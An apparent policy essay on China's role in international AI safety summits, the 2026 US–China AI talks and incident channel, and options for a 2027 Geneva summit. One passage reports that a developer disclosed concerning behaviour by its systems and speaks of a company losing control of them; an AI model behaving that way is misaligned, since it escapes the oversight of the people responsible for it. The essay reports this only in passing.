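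China's summit record is consistent with this preference. China endorsed the general opening texts at Bletchley on frontier AI and The Hague on military AI, but not the more detailed texts that followed at the two Seoul summits. It endorsed again when the civil summits returned to general language in Paris and New Delhi, but did not endorse the 20 principles at the military summit in A Coruña. The text's level of detail would therefore have predicted China's choice at all seven summits. The host's alliances would have predicted it less well, because China endorsed texts from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France.

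The pattern is easy to see in retrospect, but seven cases are too few to prove it, especially since the hosts may never have asked China to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Shanghai treaty is more specific than any of the summit texts, but its details concern how to run an organisation, while the texts China avoided gave more detail on how governments should control AI systems. China may object mainly to other governments writing that kind of detail for it.

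Who is president predicts whether the United States will endorse a summit text better than the text's content does. Biden's government endorsed the texts from The Hague and Bletchley and both of those from Seoul. Trump's refused the Paris and A Coruña texts and accepted only the New Delhi Declaration, which required very little of anyone. American endorsements have therefore covered more than China's but been less durable, as with the promise to work on the scientific report. China has had the same leader throughout and a steadier position. But it has so far had to give up almost nothing to honour the summit texts it endorsed, so its steadiness is poor evidence of what it would do if one of them required a significant sacrifice.

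## Deciding whether and how to include China

When the British government had to decide in 2023 whether to invite China to Bletchley Park, supporters and critics of the invitation could only predict how China would behave. Later hosts can check most of those predictions against China's record since then, which gives them a better basis for the same decision.

### The argument over Britain's invitation

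Britain's relations with Beijing were already strained before it invited China by several security rows, including one over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, according to AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. The government invited China anyway because of its weight in technology. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries. Sunak said that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all of them. The case for inviting China rested on predictions that governments would come to share an understanding of the risks and would gain a line of contact for when something went wrong.

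Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, was the best-known opponent of inviting China. In October 2023 she asked him to withdraw the invitation, City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded Sunak that Oliver Dowden, by then his deputy, had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020 over similar concerns. She also wrote that no reasonable person expected China to keep to any agreement made at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*.

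Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, reported that others likened the government's stance to appeasement. That comparison implies that China would gain standing as a responsible power without restraining itself. The researcher's arrest added a fear of espionage. Whenever a host needs Beijing's consent to a text, people also suspect that the negotiators will weaken it.

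Some people who favoured engagement were also cautious. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance, but that this required a delicate approach to China. According to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, Sunak couldn't say with complete certainty that Chinese officials would attend, even though Beijing had accepted. After the summit, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged that the prime minister had withstood the controversy, and noted that Elon Musk had called China's involvement "essential". Gill was judging Sunak's politics at home, so his verdict is little evidence of whether either side had predicted China's behaviour correctly.

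### How the predictions fared

Supporters of inviting China were largely right that it would help establish shared facts, since China has taken part in every edition of the scientific report that came out of Bletchley. But China may not have needed the invitation to take part in the report, because Mexico has a seat on the report's panel and did not attend the summit.

The prediction about lines of contact has been less accurate. The officials who negotiated with Washington on AI in 2026 were not the ones who had gone to Bletchley, where a vice minister of science led the Chinese delegation. Some contacts also predate the summit. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant discusses an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University had by then led for seven years.

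Truss's prediction that China would break its word has not come true, but it has hardly been tested, because China made few promises at Bletchley that would have been hard to keep.

The risk of Chinese espionage at the summit was probably small because there was little to steal. The UK published summaries of the roundtables and most likely kept China out of the session on testing. There is also no public evidence that the Chinese delegation used the summit for espionage, but this is only slightly reassuring because successful spies don't leave public evidence. Espionage would be a more serious worry at a meeting where institutes compared unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities.

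The critics have a stronger case on legitimacy. China got a speaking slot in the opening plenary, its state media publicised the Declaration, and it gave up very little in return. But it is hard to find anything this prestige later enabled China to do. Most founding members of China's own AI organisation had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and had their own reasons to join.

The fear that including China would dilute the text is easier to test, because there is some evidence of what the host wanted beforehand. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported two weeks before the summit that Sunak wanted countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Declaration that China endorsed refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". So the host's strongest description of the risk stayed in the text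 even though China took part.

China's presence may also have weakened the Bletchley Declaration. On 30 October 2023, two days before the declaration, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes the code as somewhat prescriptive about what developers should do, with more emphasis on democracy and human rights. Without China, the Bletchley countries could perhaps have agreed on something closer to this code. But China's absence would not have guaranteed a firmer text. India, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda would still have taken part, and the Seoul ministers wrote a fairly soft text without China six months later.

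### The talks of 2026

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the United States and China first agreed to hold official talks on AI. They met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons followed later in 2024, but the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society points out, so the two governments had to start again in 2026.

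President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to a report on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn.

The second step came in September, when the US and China held talks on AI. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the planned talks would be the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. They took place around the time of trade consultations, shortly before Xi came to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive. The leaders met on 24 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), largely reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced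 a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and an agreement between the two countries to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The third step was the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

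Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. The White House wrote in September that the "next exchange" would take place by November 2026, which suggests that it regarded the September talks as the first. Bessent planned to use the APEC meetings to discuss AI safety, and the two leaders discussed it there. But as of late November, there appears to be no public record of a separate session after September. The deadline was loose enough that the White House could reasonably claim a conversation in Shenzhen met it.

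The incident channel is less advanced than the September announcement suggested. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, and VOA reported that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to "explore" such a mechanism.

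### Two sets of accounts and no joint text

The governments do not appear to have published a joint text on AI after any of the three meetings. Each gave its own account, and the accounts only partly overlap.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Mostly about trade and investment | The leaders agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November; an incident channel; an agreed term, "super intelligence" | The dialogue can continue; both sides should prevent misuse; AI must stay under human control. China also announced the incident channel |
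| Shenzhen, November | Joint guardrails (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | Both sides should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The difference in emphasis in May extended beyond AI. According to To Vima (2026), the White House presented the visit as a businesslike reset of trade, and Beijing as the start of a longer framework for "strategic stability".

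The two governments' accounts match most closely in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says the two sides can exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", the same phrase the White House used for the dialogue's purpose. Officials from both sides had probably agreed on that wording before publishing it separately.

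The White House wrote in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of their Shenzhen meeting two months later, Trump uses the new term but Xi still says "artificial intelligence". The choice of term is unimportant in itself, but if the two sides had different ideas of what they had agreed to call the technology, they may well have had different ideas about guardrails too.

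This matters most for the supposed agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The White House had published no readout of its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* came out shortly after the meeting. In the AI passage of Global Times' (2026) English version of the Chinese readout, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. The leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one, since Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration after their three-way meeting the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

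AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways in one interview. He said first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and elsewhere that no "major military operation" would start without a human. An air-defence system choosing which incoming missile to shoot down would fall under the first description but probably not the second. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would meet it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

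The Lima understanding of 2024 is narrower than what Bessent described, but it is much better evidence of agreement because both governments put it in their readouts. The Shenzhen agreement is known only from one American official's account. That account may be accurate, and Beijing had not publicly contradicted it by late November, but nobody could hold China to it. American conduct doesn't show whether the account is accurate. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that the US defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. But a military could expand its use of drones and still require a person to approve each major operation.

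### What brought the two governments back to the table

These talks came through the trade relationship more than through officials who had met at AI summits, since a Treasury secretary and a vice premier led the preparations. Neither government mentioned the summits in the AI passages of its September account. CSIS argued in 2023 that the Bletchley Declaration gave China and the West a common language for discussing shared interests, and Xi's phrase about human control sounds like a summit text. But China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its own Global AI Governance Initiative, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

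Bletchley may have helped indirectly by making AI safety a normal subject for senior officials to discuss. Consistent with this, the US and China agreed to hold talks in November 2023, soon after the summit. But both governments had other reasons to want results from the Biden–Xi meeting that month, and that first channel for talks later collapsed.

The leaders' own interests explain more. In the Brookings conversation, the participant said US–China dialogue on AI rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Each side fears attacks and accidents that could start in the other country, and both leaders wanted to show they could manage the relationship. Trump also had domestic reasons. A Taiwanese academic told CNA that Trump badly needed a success after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and KJZZ linked his announcement of guardrails to growing technology outages in the United States.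 According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators have suggested that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

Incidents probably also influenced the talks, though they affected their form more than the decision to hold them. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before the most alarming incidents of 2026 became public. By September, OpenAI had disclosed several cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its systems, and Bessent was concentrating on a channel for reporting incidents. After a company loses control of its own systems, a government has good reason to want warning of the next case, whether or not its ministers have endorsed a declaration.

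The summits may therefore have contributed a little to the talks, but the talks would probably have happened without them. One way to find out is to ask the officials who drafted the September agreement which earlier texts they consulted.

### Chip controls and a declaration among ten

The same governments that discussed safety were also trying to limit each other's power. At APEC, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that could stifle the technology. A day later he announced guardrails with Xi. These positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules written by a large group and is willing to make a deal with one rival. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

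On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead and that American labs were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He described the AI race and the agreement on military decisions as two very different matters. Beijing has so far treated them separately too, and held the meeting despite the new controls. If it suspended the dialogue in response to further controls, that would be good evidence that competition and safety can't stay separate.

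The San Francisco Declaration is the clearest case of cooperation that leaves China out. The United States signed it on 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. All but Qatar had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

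In the State Department's text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted, the ten signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security. They declare a common understanding that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential. Tseng points out that they do not name China, though they define sensitive technologies partly by the advantage "hostile actors" could gain from stealing them. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience.

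The Chinese foreign ministry called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groupings. That objection would be stronger against a safety agreement than against this pact, which is aimed at technology theft. Such a pact is partly meant to keep rivals out, and a state has no general right to join it. But if the working group on AI security began writing standards for testing models, China could fairly complain that it had again been left out of work whose results it would be asked to accept.

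*US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites an American official who expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the agreement the following week.

### Wide membership or demanding terms

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI was dangerous and that they should study it together. This asked little of China. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the European Union agreed, without China, to build a network of institutes that test models. That agreement asked more of its members, and they have since run joint tests and written guidance, but they have no influence over how Chinese developers test their models.

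A simple model shows what a host is trading. Suppose a share *s* of the risk from frontier AI arises in China. A wide agreement cuts the risk everywhere by a fraction *w*, while a narrow one cuts it by a larger fraction *n*, but only outside China. The wide agreement does more good if

*w* > (1 − *s*) × *n*.

If China accounts for 30% of the risk and the narrow agreement would cut its members' risk by 20%, the wide agreement has to cut total risk by more than 14% to be better. A wide agreement that cut risk by only 10%, half the narrow one's rate, would be worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of China's share of the risk, *s*.

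The model probably understates the value of including China, for two reasons. First, some dangers depend on the least careful developer. If one company releases a publicly downloadable AI model that can help make a biological weapon, careful testing elsewhere gives much less protection. Second, governments may be less willing to slow down their own companies if a major rival stays outside, which would reduce *n*. However, the model assumes that a wide agreement changes something. If *w* is close to zero, as it arguably was for most of the Bletchley Declaration, a narrow agreement that does anything at all is likely to be better.

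A small group doesn't guarantee demanding terms. The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories, the same as the number of countries in the Seoul Statement of Intent, but the part after "Do hereby declare" contains an understanding and no promise to take any particular step. Its working groups may do more. The ten countries at Seoul were all willing to let their institutes compare methods, and this probably mattered more than their number.

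One common answer to the trade-off is to start small and expand. A policymaker told CSIS in 2023 that this was the idea behind the G7's code, with like-minded allies agreeing on principles first and a broader group joining later. However, the institutes' network has not added a member since it began. San Francisco looks set to grow, but by adding other American partners. It is also harder to persuade a large power to join a text it did not help write, and China's behaviour at the two Seoul summits is consistent with that.

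The trade-off applies to each text, not to the summit as a whole. At Bletchley, for example, the UK got both a broad declaration and a narrower testing plan.

### The choices open to a host

A host can combine several of the options below, and most of them cost little apart from negotiating time.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Invite every state to every session | Nobody can blame exclusion for refusing a text | Governments move the real discussion to private side meetings |
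| Reserve some sessions | Institutes can discuss sensitive tests | Excluded states send junior officials, or stop coming |
| One text for everyone | Easy to understand and to quote | No endorser has to change anything |
| A core text with optional annexes | Willing states can go further without losing the rest | Only close allies join the annexes, or negotiators move everything useful out of the core |
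| A technical track | Experts can make progress when ministers can't | Regular meetings but no published results |
| Named deadlines and reports | Outsiders can see who has acted | Late reports, or reports that describe only intentions |

The argument for restricting attendance at some sessions is strongest where participants would reveal something that could help an attacker or spoil a test, and weak for a discussion of what severe risk means. A host that restricts a session should announce in advance who may attend and why, using a criterion that a government could try to meet. "States with a body that tests frontier models and that accept these rules on confidentiality" is a better criterion than "like-minded states" because China could work towards the first.

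The host should also publish which states it offered each text to. This would have answered the most important open question about Seoul. Publication might embarrass governments that declined, and some would prefer to decline privately, so the host would need to explain the practice before sharing any draft.

A host could attach three or four annexes to a core text that everyone endorses, with a separate list of endorsing states for each annex. The leaders at Seoul set a precedent for this form by attaching their Statement of Intent to the Seoul Declaration, although the same governments agreed to both. China might accept an annex on reporting incidents and decline one on thresholds. Observers would then know which parts it objected to, which they can't tell when it doesn't endorse a single long text. The danger is that a state could too easily take credit for endorsing the core text while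 avoiding the commitments in the annexes, so the core text needs at least one commitment that somebody can check.

A technical track has some support in China. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics, including technical exchanges on evaluating models, exercises based on AI incidents, and ways of communicating about them. As a cautious first project, Chinese and foreign institutes could run the same harmless test on the same openly available model and publish their results side by side. If the results differed, the institutes would learn something about their methods without handing over a dangerous dataset. If they could not do this within a year, the track would probably not be worth continuing.

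Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* examines earlier arrangements between Washington and Beijing, such as the military talks on safety at sea, and finds that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. A summit deadline should likewise identify who must do what. "Each endorsing state will name an office to receive reports of serious AI incidents by 31 December" does this, whereas "The next exchange will occur by November" leaves open who is to meet and what they should produce. The drawback is that some states will endorse the vaguer wording and refuse the more specific one, though the host also learns something from that.

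### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland is well placed to try this. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it is not a member of the institutes' network in its own right and was not part of the group that signed in San Francisco. The summit's framework is still open, and Swiss officials have time to circulate a draft to every invited government, perhaps in early 2027, so that China does not receive a text that others have already settled.

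The United States may be harder to satisfy than China. It refused the Paris statement and rejects global regulation, but it endorsed voluntary principles in New Delhi and has agreed to an incident channel with China. Both governments could therefore plausibly accept a short voluntary core text under which each state would name a contact for serious AI incidents by the end of 2027 and publish a two-page report on its testing arrangements before the 2028 summit. These commitments are modest, but anyone could check whether states had met them, and they would extend incident reporting to countries outside the US–China channel.

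The Swiss could put the more difficult matters in annexes, one on comparing test methods and another on thresholds for severe risk. China is more likely to join an annex if its officials help draft it, so they should have the same chance to contribute as American and European officials. The drawback is that China may ask for softer wording or for passages on development that others think irrelevant. The Swiss could limit the effect of such requests by setting a date after which willing states would go ahead without the rest.

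China and the United States may well both decline to join the annex on thresholds. The remaining states could still develop proposals, but without the two countries that have the leading developers, their work would have little direct effect on frontier models. It might then be better to drop that annex than to announce it as a success. The incident contacts would still be worth keeping, because a country hit by an AI-driven attack needs someone it can call at any hour more than it needs an agreed definition.

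Full attendance makes sense for the plenaries and the ministers' session, with one closed technical session for institutes that accept the confidentiality rules. Swiss officials would know by the end of 2027 whether this design had worked at all by counting the states that had named a contact. If China and the United States had both named one and answered a test call, the result would be modest but easier to verify than most of what governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul.
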